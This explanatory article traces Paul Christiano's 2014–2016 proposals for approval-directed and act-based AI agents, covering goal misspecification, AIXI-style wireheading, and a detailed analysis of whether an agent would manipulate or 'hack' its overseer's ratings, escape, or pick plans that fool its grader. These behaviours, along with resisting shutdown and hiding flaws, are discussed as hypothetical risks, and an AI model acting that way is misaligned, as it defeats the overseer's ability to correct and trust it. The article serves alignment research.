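# Approval-directed and act-based agents as alignment proposals for machine learning, 2014 to 2016

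## Background: goal-directed AI and AI risk research in 2014

Most designs for highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems give the system a goal to pursue. An approval-directed agent instead takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate highest. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed the idea in a blog post in December 2014. Over the next two years he revised it several times and came to group it with related designs as "act-based agents". The first version was a fairly loose sketch, and the later ones came closer to a method for training a real system.

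In 2014, AI risk researchers worried mostly about the goals of AI systems, which helps explain the interest in alternatives to goal-directed AI.

### Goals that are nearly right

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome its designers have set it to bring about. The standard illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximiser, which *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, traces to a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a company gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Ordering more wire serves that goal, and so does buying the wire supplier. Stopping anyone from switching the system off also serves it, because the system makes no paperclips when it is off. The system could harm people without any ill will towards them, because they own many things it could use as raw material.

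Asking for only a thousand paperclips helps less than one might hope. After making the thousandth, the system may still have miscounted because of a faulty sensor, so it can always slightly raise its chance of success by recounting with better instruments and keeping people away from the pile. The owner meant something like "make about a thousand and don't fuss". The stated goal differs only slightly from that, and the difference does no harm while the machine is weak.

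Steve Omohundro claimed in a 2008 paper that any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Nick Bostrom later defended this idea under the name "instrumental convergence", and his book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, brought it to a much wider audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main organisation doing technical work on AI risk in 2014.

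The worry was acute because an agent with the wrong goal would generally have reason to keep it. Changing the goal would make the outcome the agent wants less likely. In *Approval-directed agents*, Christiano (2014) concluded that a machine with the wrong goals might never correct the mistake on its own, and would have a motive to hide it from people who could fix it. On this view, the designers have to get the goal right at the start, or at least before the system is strong enough to resist them.

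These arguments apply only if the machine is goal-directed. The usual reason for expecting someone to build such a machine was that goals are useful, because people want machines that find good plans without supervision. Christiano had often defended this view, but by late 2014 he thought the question was less settled than the view's defenders supposed. He observed that most thinking about AI safety had asked how to make a machine's goals agreeable to humans without asking whether it needed goals.

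### Indirect normativity

If a machine's goal has to be right and people cannot write down what they value, one option is to describe a method for finding out what is good and have the machine pursue whatever that method would produce. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a short entry by Pablo on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the typical case as a reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The programmer specifies those conditions instead of the values themselves.

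Christiano had tried to make this exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), a post on his earlier blog. The post defined a goal that amounted to whatever a person would settle on after an enormously long, idealised deliberation, and it specified the whole process mathematically. He did not consider the goal an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precisely specified one that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if a machine pursued it without further restrictions.

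Two difficulties with that scheme are relevant to what he did next. The first is that a person who thinks for that long may change in strange ways. Looking back in 2014, Christiano called the process of reflection "truly outlandish" and noted that someone inside it might stop caring about the real world or become convinced of living in a simulation. The second is that an idealised judge who has to evaluate outcomes must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Approval-direction also relies on a person's considered judgement to define what the AI should do, but it asks for much less, since the person judges one action at a time after a few hours' thought.

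### Learning machines as they stood in 2014

Christiano's posts assume some familiarity with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

In supervised learning, the system sees inputs *x* labelled with outputs *f(x)*, such as photographs with correct captions, and learns to predict *f(x)* for new inputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions without being told the right answer, receives a number called the reward after it acts, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An RL system looks much more like the paperclip maximiser, with reward in place of paperclips.

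A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error, usually by gradient descent, or to raise a reward. Neural networks won over most researchers in image recognition after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used one to win the main annual contest by a wide margin. In 2013 researchers at the London company DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train networks to play several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and Google bought the company in January 2014. Progress on language was well behind. No system in 2014 could give sensible answers to arbitrary questions in plain English, so the machine Christiano imagined, which could be asked what an overseer would think of an action, did not exist.

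It was also unclear whether general intelligence would emerge from this sort of training. In the 2014 post, Christiano set the question aside and supposed "some black box that did all of the hard work". He considered it unlikely but possible that people would reach human-level AI by searching blindly through possible agents and keeping the ones that behaved intelligently. He expected such searches to produce parts of larger systems, such as an object-recognition network in a navigation system. *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2015) instead assumed a powerful RL algorithm and built the proposal on top of it.

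The other reference point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. At every step, AIXI considers all the computer programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some fixed horizon, using those weights to average over the programs. No real computer can carry out this calculation.

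AI risk researchers liked AIXI as a test case because it shows unconstrained reward maximisation. The reward arrives through some input, such as a keyboard on which a person types a score. A clever enough maximiser works out that its reward is whatever comes in from the keyboard, and that seizing the keyboard yields more reward than doing good work. This is usually called wireheading. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists it as one of several sources of misalignment, alongside incorrect reward functions and situations that differ from those the system trained in. Whether trained networks would ever behave much like AIXI was an open question in 2014. Christiano used AIXI as the baseline to improve on.

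### Christiano and the places where people argued

Christiano was working on a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, says he received the degree in 2017 and started doing alignment research at OpenAI afterward. OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

Christiano worked with people he disagreed with. In August 2014 he and Katja Grace launched AI Impacts, a website on the likely course of AI progress, with funding that came through MIRI. The same year he co-wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and several others on computer programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other's behaviour. MIRI's programme rested on the belief that a mathematical theory of ideal rational agents should come first, and Christiano's proposals were partly an argument that some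 of that theory could wait.

Most of the posts appeared on Christiano's Medium blog, "AI Control". In these posts, "AI control" means the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users want, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. This problem is now usually called AI alignment. Researchers now tend to reserve "AI control" for safeguards that should hold even if the system is working against its operators. In the later interview with Filan, Christiano described alignment as the AI "trying to do what you want it to do".

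Discussion took place on several sites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009, was the general forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. Christiano announced the first post there and asked readers to leave line-by-line comments on Medium and big-picture comments on LessWrong. More mathematical discussion took place on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI launched on 4 November 2014, about a month before the post. Arbital, a site for explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to set up, hosted a copy of the whole blog with its own comments. The Arbital copies are undated, so they can't be used to establish the order of events.

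The AI Alignment Forum, which superseded MIRI's forum according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, officially opened on 29 October 2018. The same day, Christiano (2018) began reissuing some of his early posts there as a series, *Iterated Amplification*, and many readers know them only in that form. The reissued 2014 post includes a note, written by 2016, in which he withdrew his earlier doubts and said he now thought one could probably build approval-directed agents by blind search or gradient descent. The 2018 version therefore makes the 2014 text look less doubtful on that point than it was.

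### The main posts, December 2014 to late 2016

Dates below that include a day are those of the original Medium posts. The year for *Concrete approval-directed agents* comes from the bibliography of Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

- **December 2014.** *Approval-directed agents*: the first definition of the idea.
- **19 September 2015.** *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway*: copying a person's behaviour compared with maximising that person's approval.
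- **28 November 2015.** *Abstract approval-direction*: the proposal set against a similar agent that maximises a utility function, meaning a numerical score for outcomes.
- **2015, month uncertain.** *Concrete approval-directed agents*: the version that starts from a powerful RL algorithm.
- **5 December 2015.** *Scalable AI control*: whether a safety method goes on working as the AI becomes more capable.
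- **Undated, probably late 2015 or early 2016.** *Act-based agents*: the umbrella term for approval, imitation and narrow value learning.
- **3 January 2016.** *Active Learning for Opaque, Powerful Predictors*: how a learner whose workings are hidden should choose which cases to ask a human about.
- **21 February 2016.** *Approval-directed algorithm learning*: approval carried over to systems that learn algorithms.
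- **February 2016.** *ALBA*, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization": a scheme that builds each new overseer out of the previous agent.
- **1 April 2016.** *The Informed Oversight Problem*: how an overseer can learn enough of what the agent knows to rate it properly.
- **Later in 2016.** Posts on amplification, which means making a slower but more capable system out of an existing agent, and on aligning AI built with existing machine learning techniques.

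## Approval-directed agents as first defined

The December 2014 post describes an AI system, Arthur, that acts for a person, Hugh, who is its overseer. Each time Arthur has a choice to make, it estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it for a long time. Arthur then follows one instruction: "Take the action with the highest expected rating."

The definition uses the expected rating because Arthur can't be sure what Hugh would think. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to send an email now. Its model of Hugh gives a 70% chance that he would rate sending it 0.9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it 0.2, so the expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If waiting until morning has an expected rating of 0.75, Arthur waits.

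About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the rule in symbols. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises *V(a)*, which is how good the operator would consider *a* on reflection. He compared this agent with a goal-directed one that maximises a utility function *U*. The goal-directed agent has to work out what will happen and how good that would be by the standard in its code, whereas Arthur has to work out what Hugh would think of the action. Most of the weighing of consequences then happens in Hugh's imagined deliberation.

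Building an approval-directed agent would eventually require turning "what Hugh would think" into code. In the easy case in *Approval directed agents*, a question-answering system can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each possible action, Arthur asks it what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, then takes the action with the highest expected score. At the opposite extreme, the system can handle only exact mathematical statements, such as which output a given algorithm returns, so Hugh's approval needs a mathematical definition. Christiano had tried to write such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them. He expected real systems to fall between these extremes and to share some human concepts, more or less reliably. He was least comfortable with a system that learns Hugh's approval only from labelled examples,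 which is the case closest to ordinary machine learning.

### Chess and the cap on ability

A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, while Arthur, the approval-directed agent, plays the moves that Hugh, its overseer, would rate most highly. Suppose a queen sacrifice forces checkmate twelve moves later, but Hugh studies the position all afternoon and sees only that he would lose his queen. The goal-directed program makes the sacrifice, but Arthur doesn't, even if it has calculated the line to the end.

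If Hugh would spot a fine move after an afternoon's study, but Arthur can't predict that he would, Arthur won't play that move either. Because an action has to look good to both of them, the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. No other procedure would earn higher ratings from Hugh, but as the chess game shows, a highly rated move may not be a good one.

Christiano gave five reasons why Hugh would want Arthur. The simplest is that Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee any number of Arthurs while he lies on a beach. For many jobs, the whole purpose of automation is to save the person's time. Extending a hypothetical rating takes none of Hugh's time, so the imagined Hugh can also consider each decision for far longer than would make sense if the real Hugh had to make it himself.

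The third reason, which raises the cap the most, is that Hugh can rate very small decisions instead of finished ones. In chess he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines to explore next, and the final move would follow from them. Hugh can't see that the queen sacrifice wins, but he could easily approve of looking at forcing moves first, then of looking one move deeper along a promising line, then of playing whatever a thorough search recommends. He understands each step, and together the steps find the sacrifice. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and an imagined Hugh considers each one carefully, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

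The other two reasons concern the overseer's resources. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants, hindsight or a great deal of time. The overseer can also become more capable, because one approval-directed system can help to define, advise or even act as the overseer of a stronger one. Christiano later made this idea central to his work.

All five reasons raise the cap, but they don't remove it. Christiano acknowledged in *Learn policies or goals?*, another post on the same blog, that approval-direction requires someone to determine which actions are good, and that this is hardest when the agent is much smarter than the person judging it. In 2014, one of his three main worries was that the scheme might need an extremely powerful overseer to be useful, though he was "cautiously optimistic" that it would not.

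A later post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), is less optimistic. It favors the idea of approval-direction but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training method Christiano later proposed for it. On an ordinary day a person considers several plans a second, which makes millions a year, and a useful AI system would consider vastly more. Humans could not check them all, so the system has to carry a learned stand-in for Hugh inside its own planning. The stand-in knows only what Hugh knows. If the system is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology and considers a plan framed in concepts that no human has yet formed, the stand-in has no basis for a rating. The post calls this limitation an "alignment tax", meaning ability that the developer gives up in return for safety.

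A commenter on the post replied that the machine must have built those concepts out of simpler ones, so it could explain them until the simulated human either followed the argument or had grounds to reject the plan as nonsense. This is close to Christiano's point about giving Hugh plenty of time. It should work for ideas that someone can explain in the time allowed. For other ideas, the loss in performance remains, and nobody knows how large it is.

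### Avoiding lock-in

Christiano thought the arrangement was worth its drawbacks because it would be much more forgiving of mistakes. Part of his case concerns lock-in, meaning design decisions that nobody can reverse once the system is running. Besides a wrong goal, he thought designers could lock in other choices, including the agent's decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and values into choices), its priors (the probabilities it starts from before seeing evidence) and its treatment of infinite quantities. Worse, designers may not know which choices they are locking in.

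An approval-directed agent commits to very little beyond consulting Hugh's judgement. In a situation that nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would think best, so the designers need no answer in advance. Changing Arthur is itself an action that Hugh can rate. Arthur searches for flaws in its own reasoning if Hugh would approve of the search, and repairs them if he would approve of the repair. If Hugh tells Arthur to turn itself off, Arthur does so as long as Hugh would rate shutting down above staying on, even if Arthur predicts that it could help him more by staying on. Hugh might allow exceptions for emergencies in which Arthur has better information, but he decides what counts as an emergency.

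Approval-direction also changes what it means for an agent to be stable. A goal-directed agent keeps its goal for the goal's own sake, whereas Arthur stays approval-directed only if Hugh would approve of his doing so. The overseer can change too, since Hugh would presumably like his successor to be wiser and better informed than he is. Christiano regarded this as an advantage, arguing that the overseer's values hold steady as the overseer changes.

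Approval-direction is weak where it relies on Hugh to be a good judge of overseers. Christiano himself said that the simple early overseers must approve of moving to more powerful ones and must be able to recognise which changes are improvements. If Hugh approves a bad successor, Arthur has no independent standard by which to object, and the mistake could be as hard to undo as a bad goal. One reader objected to the power to change overseers because the new overseer might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into the change, and suggested requiring an outside observer's consent. Approval-direction therefore replaces many irreversible choices with one very important choice of who judges. But this choice is easier to get roughly right than a complete goal, because Hugh already exists and Arthur's designers can point to him.

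### Failing gracefully

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and only glances at each proposal before rating it. Arthur then does whatever would look fine at a glance. Its work is careless, like that of an unsupervised employee, and Hugh soon notices. He would miss the problem only if he had deliberately approved of actions that hid it.

The paperclip maximiser would hide a flaw in its goal, because correcting it would mean fewer paperclips. Arthur's rule doesn't specify any outcome that a correction would put at risk, so a slightly wrong rule makes Arthur behave slightly wrongly without giving it a reason to defend the error.

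Christiano extended the argument to other faults. Arthur might reason badly about a correctly specified overseer, or the designers might make a mistake in the whole rating process. He thought either fault could be serious in a goal-directed machine but that an approval-directed one would probably tolerate it. If Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, the main problem would be that some of its intelligence went unused, and people could fix that by trial and error.

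Christiano also considered an Arthur that can't work out what Hugh approves of. He doubted that this would be common, because a sophisticated AI system should be good at predicting people. Even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Ordinary misunderstandings would leave the agent inert. For deeper ones, Hugh can give a high rating to the action "consult Hugh". In high-stakes settings he should sometimes do so even when Arthur has predicted his wishes correctly, because Arthur can't tell a correct prediction from a confident mistake.

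The argument is informal and depends on a guess about which mistakes are likely. Most ways of specifying Hugh badly would produce nonsense. But a bad specification could happen to pick out another intelligent judge, who could have reason to approve of actions that merely look sensible to Hugh, so that he never corrects the error. Christiano thought such an accident unlikely. A sceptic might add that Hugh notices the apathetic agent's poor work only if it is visible. Careless design of a dam, unlike careless bookkeeping, may not come to light quickly.

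### Two boxes and a diamond

Christiano later explained why approval-direction also requires less reflection. To judge "upon reflection" how good an entire future would be, a person would have to evaluate billions of years of history and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought this meant learning more than humanity now knows, becoming a very different and much wiser person, and settling every open question about what kind of society to live in. But to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the person needs the same knowledge as the system, "and nothing more".

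*Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with an AI system that has to choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection a person could find out for certain where the diamond is, and one might suppose that only a person who had done so could give the system a sound target.

An example shows why that isn't so. Suppose the system's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in A. If the system tries to predict what the perfectly informed judge would say, it gives A a 70% chance and picks A. Now replace that judge with an ordinary person who has seen the same evidence and thought about it for at least as long. This person doesn't know where the diamond is but rates A as the better pick, so the system predicts that rating and picks A again. The ideal judge's extra knowledge made no difference because the system had no access to it.

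The result changes if the ordinary person has seen less than the system. Without the evidence that favours A, the person rates the boxes equally, and the system has no reason to prefer the better one. This caps the system's ability, as in the chess game. The overseer must keep up with the system he is judging, though he needn't be all-knowing. Christiano considered it an open question whether people could do this with the help of AI assistants.

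Christiano suggested defining approval by what a person would say after a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. Reflection this modest could take place in the real world, which matters for training actual systems. It also leaves little time for the changes of mind that were a problem for his 2012 scheme.

### How Hugh should rate

The rule doesn't specify how Hugh should choose his ratings. Christiano started from the idea that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple settings, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. That would be enough if Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, because Arthur would then do as Hugh instructed. Ratings between 0 and 1 matter because Arthur usually has to guess what Hugh would say.

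Christiano showed the danger with a bridge. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across it and puts the chance of a collapse at 1%. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other. If the bridge is sound, crossing is best. If it is about to collapse, staying put is best. From Arthur's position the expected ratings are:

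- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- staying: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

So Arthur drives across, with a 1% chance of ending up in the river. The ratings depend only on which action turned out best, not on how bad the alternative would have been. Arthur would cross even if the chance of collapse were 40%, since 0.6 is more than 0.4.

One way to fix this is for Hugh to rate according to the stakes. He could rate a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, which treats a missed trip as a loss one two-hundredth as large as a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying now has 0.995, so Arthur stays. In general, if staying is rated *s* and the chance of collapse is *p*, Arthur crosses only when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. With *s* at 0.995, *p* has to be below half a per cent.

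Hugh could also rate the decision by what Arthur knew when deciding, whether or not the bridge was actually safe. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. With a 1% chance of collapse, Arthur doesn't know that, so staying gets 1 and crossing gets 0.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of staying | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
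| 1 for the action that turns out best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| By the stakes: safe crossing 1, collapse 0, staying 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Stay |
| By what Arthur knew at the time | 0 | 1 | Stay |

Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both repairs. Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is considering and why, and Hugh can't rate actions by what Arthur knows without that understanding. The example also complicates the five reasons for using Arthur. Hindsight was supposed to help make Hugh a better judge, but here his superior knowledge causes the trouble, because if he had known only what Arthur knew, he would have told it to stay off the bridge.

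### Three objections from readers

One reader of the post thought Christiano had merely hidden the hard part, the complexity of human values. The reader suspected that the proposal depended entirely on the distinction between an "outcome" and an "action", and asked Christiano to restate it without either word. Christiano answered with a simple example in which a machine outputs a string of bits that drives some equipment. Each bit can count as an action, and the same idea applies to larger units. The reader replied that this missed the point, because the complexity had only moved somewhere else.

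Christiano agreed that it had moved, and said he intended this. It now lay in the AI system's predictions of what Hugh would approve of. The advantage is that nobody has to write the values down, because the system relies on general skill at prediction, which a capable system needs anyway. In *Learn policies or goals?* he argued that the agent might need very little data about approval itself, perhaps just enough to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes he wants. It could infer those outcomes mostly by watching how people behave.

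Designers of a goal-directed agent could also try to infer values from behaviour, but they would have to recover idealised preferences, free of people's current limitations, and do it extremely carefully, because the agent would apply the result to the whole future. Preferences about an AI system's behaviour can be rougher and still be usable. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the proposal hides the problem, but the proposal still depends on good predictions in unfamiliar situations, where Hugh's past behaviour offers the least guidance.

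The same reader argued that people can't approve of actions in isolation. Hugh endorses an action in a situation because it serves some purpose. If Arthur proposes to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh can think for hours and still not know whether that is good, since it may be the first step of a walk to release an engineered virus. And if Hugh has no goals to guide his ratings, Arthur will do more or less random things.

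Christiano accepted that Hugh has to reason about how well each action serves his goals, and that Arthur has to reason, or at least generalise, about Hugh's judgements. Approval-direction therefore leaves out only the fixed goal inside the machine, and Hugh still has goals. In the original post Christiano had observed that thinking about actions often coincides with thinking about goals. To decide what a piece of his own code should do next, he very often began by asking what end result he wanted.

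Hugh still can't rate the movement of Arthur's foot without knowing where Arthur is going. The post sketches some solutions. Hugh could have enough time and resources to understand Arthur's thinking. Different imagined Hughs could pass information to one another, so that each knows what the others have already approved. Or Hugh could approve only those changes in Arthur's thinking that someone can make comprehensible to him. Christiano called the details "illustrative at best". The solutions also make it somewhat less plausible that Hugh can oversee billions of tiny decisions, since he needs more background to judge smaller decisions. Another reader asked which decisions Hugh would oversee, and worried about circular reasoning. The AI system might persuade him that its actions were fine because its method was fine, and that the method was fine because he would approve of each action.

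Other readers asked whether Arthur was anything more than a copy of Hugh. If a machine can simulate Hugh well enough to know his opinion of everything, the builders might as well let the simulation act. The reply was that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person, just as a goal-directed agent does not simulate the universe. A delivery company's route planner predicts how long a trip will take without modelling every car on the road, and Arthur can likewise use a crude forecast of Hugh's ratings. Developers could build a poor approval-directed agent with existing methods and then improve it, whereas a poor copy of a human mind may be useless.

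As the forecasts improve, the difference shrinks. An Arthur that could predict Hugh perfectly would behave much more like an emulation, a working copy of Hugh's mind on a computer, a point conceded in the reply. But this Arthur would be copying Hugh's considered verdict on an action, reached with whatever time and equipment the definition allows him. Hugh could also use Arthur's help to reach that verdict, in which case Arthur would be seeking the approval of a better judge than Hugh alone.

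## Whether an approval-directed agent would manipulate its overseer

If ratings guide an agent's choices, the agent may have a reason to manipulate the person who gives them. AIXI has such a reason, since seizing the keyboard gets it more reward. In the 2014 post, Christiano denied that Arthur has the same incentive. He wrote that even in the hardest version of the proposal, where Arthur learns what Hugh approves of only from examples, Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". A commenter on LessWrong thought this claim was too strong, and turned out to be partly right.

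### An AIXI that looks one step ahead

In the learning-from-examples version, Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of approval[T](*a*), the rating Hugh would give to action *a* at step *T*. At each step, he acts on those forecasts and records what his sensors show. Hugh can enter ratings at any time, for any step and any action, including actions Arthur never took. If Arthur is clever enough, he eventually learns that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh enters.

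The commenter thought this sounded a lot like AIXI with a time horizon of one step, an agent that tries to maximise only its next reward. Such an agent might learn that it can get the top rating by seizing the terminal and entering the rating itself. The commenter asked why Arthur would not learn the same thing.

Christiano agreed that this version of the proposal was much weaker than the others and shared some of the short-sighted AIXI's faults. But he found a horizon of one step much less scary than a long one, because a short-sighted AIXI tries to take over only if it can succeed within that step. The commenter answered that the length of a step depends on the model Arthur learns. Arthur might cut the link to the terminal with one action, then take as long as he liked to reach the terminal and enter a rating for that action. Or there might be an argument that would change Hugh's values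 and make him approve of Arthur if he read it. The commenter thought Arthur would show it to him, for the same reason the short-sighted AIXI would.

Christiano replied that an action can score well because of what it is or because it changes how Hugh rates things. AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. Arthur can separate them because Hugh also rates actions that Arthur didn't take, so Arthur can compare two actions as the same Hugh would judge them.

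Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but taking X makes him add 0.2 to all his ratings, so he would then rate them 0.7 and 0.8. The short-sighted AIXI takes X, because it would receive 0.7 for X and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur takes Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not his ratings are inflated.

### NULL and HACK

A manipulation that also makes Hugh approve of manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose Arthur can choose NULL, which does nothing, or HACK, which alters Hugh's judgement.

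| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after a hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI compares the 0.9 rating it would get for doing nothing, from an unhacked Hugh (its overseer), with the 1.0 rating it would get for hacking him, from a hacked Hugh. It hacks him because that rating is higher.

Arthur starts from *p*, the probability he gives to Hugh being hacked by the time the rating comes in. (Christiano's comment attached the probabilities to the wrong ratings, and this is the corrected form.) His expected ratings are:

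- NULL: 0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*
- HACK: 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*

HACK comes out ahead only when 1.7*p* is greater than 0.8, which means *p* above 8/17, or about 47%.

Only Arthur can hack Hugh in this example, so *p* is Arthur's forecast of his own behaviour. If he estimates *p* at 5%, NULL scores 0.86 and HACK scores 0.145, so he leaves Hugh alone and the low forecast was right. If he estimates it at 60%, NULL scores 0.42 and HACK scores 0.64, so he hacks Hugh and the high forecast was also right. Christiano acknowledged that it was hard to know which would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome.

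So the 2014 sentence was too strong, though Arthur is still less prone to hacking than AIXI, which hacks whenever the hacked rating beats the honest one. Arthur has no motive to hack unless he already expects to. Christiano thought the main danger came from outsiders who might create that expectation. Someone who displaced Hugh could give high ratings to the actions that had helped displace him. If people can fill in ratings for earlier steps, Arthur might also predict that he will later escape and retroactively approve of the escape, and act on that prediction now.

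The argument fails if Hugh rates only the actions Arthur actually takes. Arthur would then have seen ratings of NULL only from a normal Hugh and ratings of HACK only from a hacked one, so he would be comparing 0.9 with 1.0, as AIXI does.

### Smaller actions and uninfluenced ratings

Christiano didn't put much weight on this difference from AIXI. He expected more protection from two precautions that an overseer could take.

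One safeguard is to keep Arthur's actions too small for any of them to contain a whole plan for seizing control. The problem returns if Hugh wants Arthur's help with choosing whole plans, but in an easier form, since Hugh can watch the plan unfold and step in. However, Hugh finds very small actions hard to judge.

The other precaution is for Hugh to rate each action as he would if it had not happened. HACK then gets 0.1 and NULL gets 0.9, and Arthur's prediction of his own action no longer enters the calculation. This is stronger in theory, but it requires ratings from a Hugh whom the action hasn't affected.

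Hugh, the overseer, can't personally rate everything. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposed that whenever the system needs feedback, it should flip a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. On heads, it consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten of them to a human. The answers can come long afterwards, so a group, or even a democracy, could give them instead of one person.

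*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes counterfactual oversight as ordinary supervised learning in which people label a random sample of the system's real decisions after it has made them. If the learner can't predict which decisions will be checked, it can't tell them apart from the rest, so good behaviour on the checked decisions has to carry over to the others. This is a strong answer to an agent that behaves well only when someone is checking, but it doesn't address an agent whose actions change the checker. Christiano wrote that all oversight depends on the system's cooperation, and that a counterfactual loop doesn't fundamentally change this.

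### Approval inside the agent

So far only Arthur's visible actions have been approval-directed. But predicting Hugh takes a lot of computation, and Arthur might choose his calculations with the goal of predicting well. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano asked whether an apparently approval-directed agent might have internal goals.

Christiano proposed that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. Christiano thought this might even be safer than maximising Hugh's approval of the final action alone. Hugh will sometimes give high ratings to things he doesn't understand, and an agent that maximises his ratings might search for those mistakes and exploit them. If Hugh also has to approve of each step in Arthur's thinking, he is unlikely to approve of that search.

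An approval-directed agent can't choose every internal step by working out whether Hugh, its overseer, would approve, because working that out itself requires steps such as moving data between registers. A program moves that data simply because that is the next instruction. Christiano thought goal-directed agents were in the same position. Both ultimately rely on simple heuristics that someone chose, or that the system learned, because they tend to give the right results.

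He also gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. The rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some examples "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his answer, and the model could also have decided when to ask him for more labels. Such a model would be a small approval-directed component, and he thought these were often easier to build than goal-directed ones at the time. He conceded that data about what leads to what is far more plentiful than data about what a user approves of.

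Readers were not persuaded that this solved anything. One wrote that each level can solve the problem for the level above but then faces it on its own level. Christiano answered that trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level underneath the lowest approval-directed one. This reply is reasonable if the bottom level consists of simple heuristics, but less reassuring if it is a powerful learned system whose workings nobody can read, like those developers now build. *Abstract approval-direction* proposes that each internal decision could have its own approval function, or that all of them could serve the rating of the final action. Christiano preferred separate functions but admitted that if they were too crude, the internal parts might end up serving the final rating anyway.

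Christiano's largest worry about the scheme was that approval-directed parts might not produce approval-directed behaviour at the top level. He thought the process might be more brittle than getting goal-directed behaviour from goal-directed parts.

### Plans that fool the reader

Rating actions before they happen protects Hugh from their effects, but he still has to read a description of each one. Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system trained on ratings would have an incentive to propose actions that distort a person's judgement just by being looked at. He noted that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

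An agent trained to predict what it will see might reason that most copies of itself exist inside simulations, and so predict what those copies would see. Anyone able to run enough simulated copies could then influence its predictions, and many people would have reason to try if the system were powerful. Christiano said it was hard to know how serious this problem was.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later made a general argument against designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them, because they give the system a reason to search for plans that the grader misjudges. He doubted that anyone would find a grading rule able to withstand such a search and called the designs doomed. In the discussion that followed, he included approval-directed agents among them.

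The more descriptions Arthur searches, the more likely he is to pick one that Hugh badly overrates. Suppose Hugh badly overrates one description in a million. Arthur will almost never come across one of these if he compares ten descriptions, but if he searches a billion, he will come across about a thousand, and since he picks the highest rating, he will probably pick one of them.

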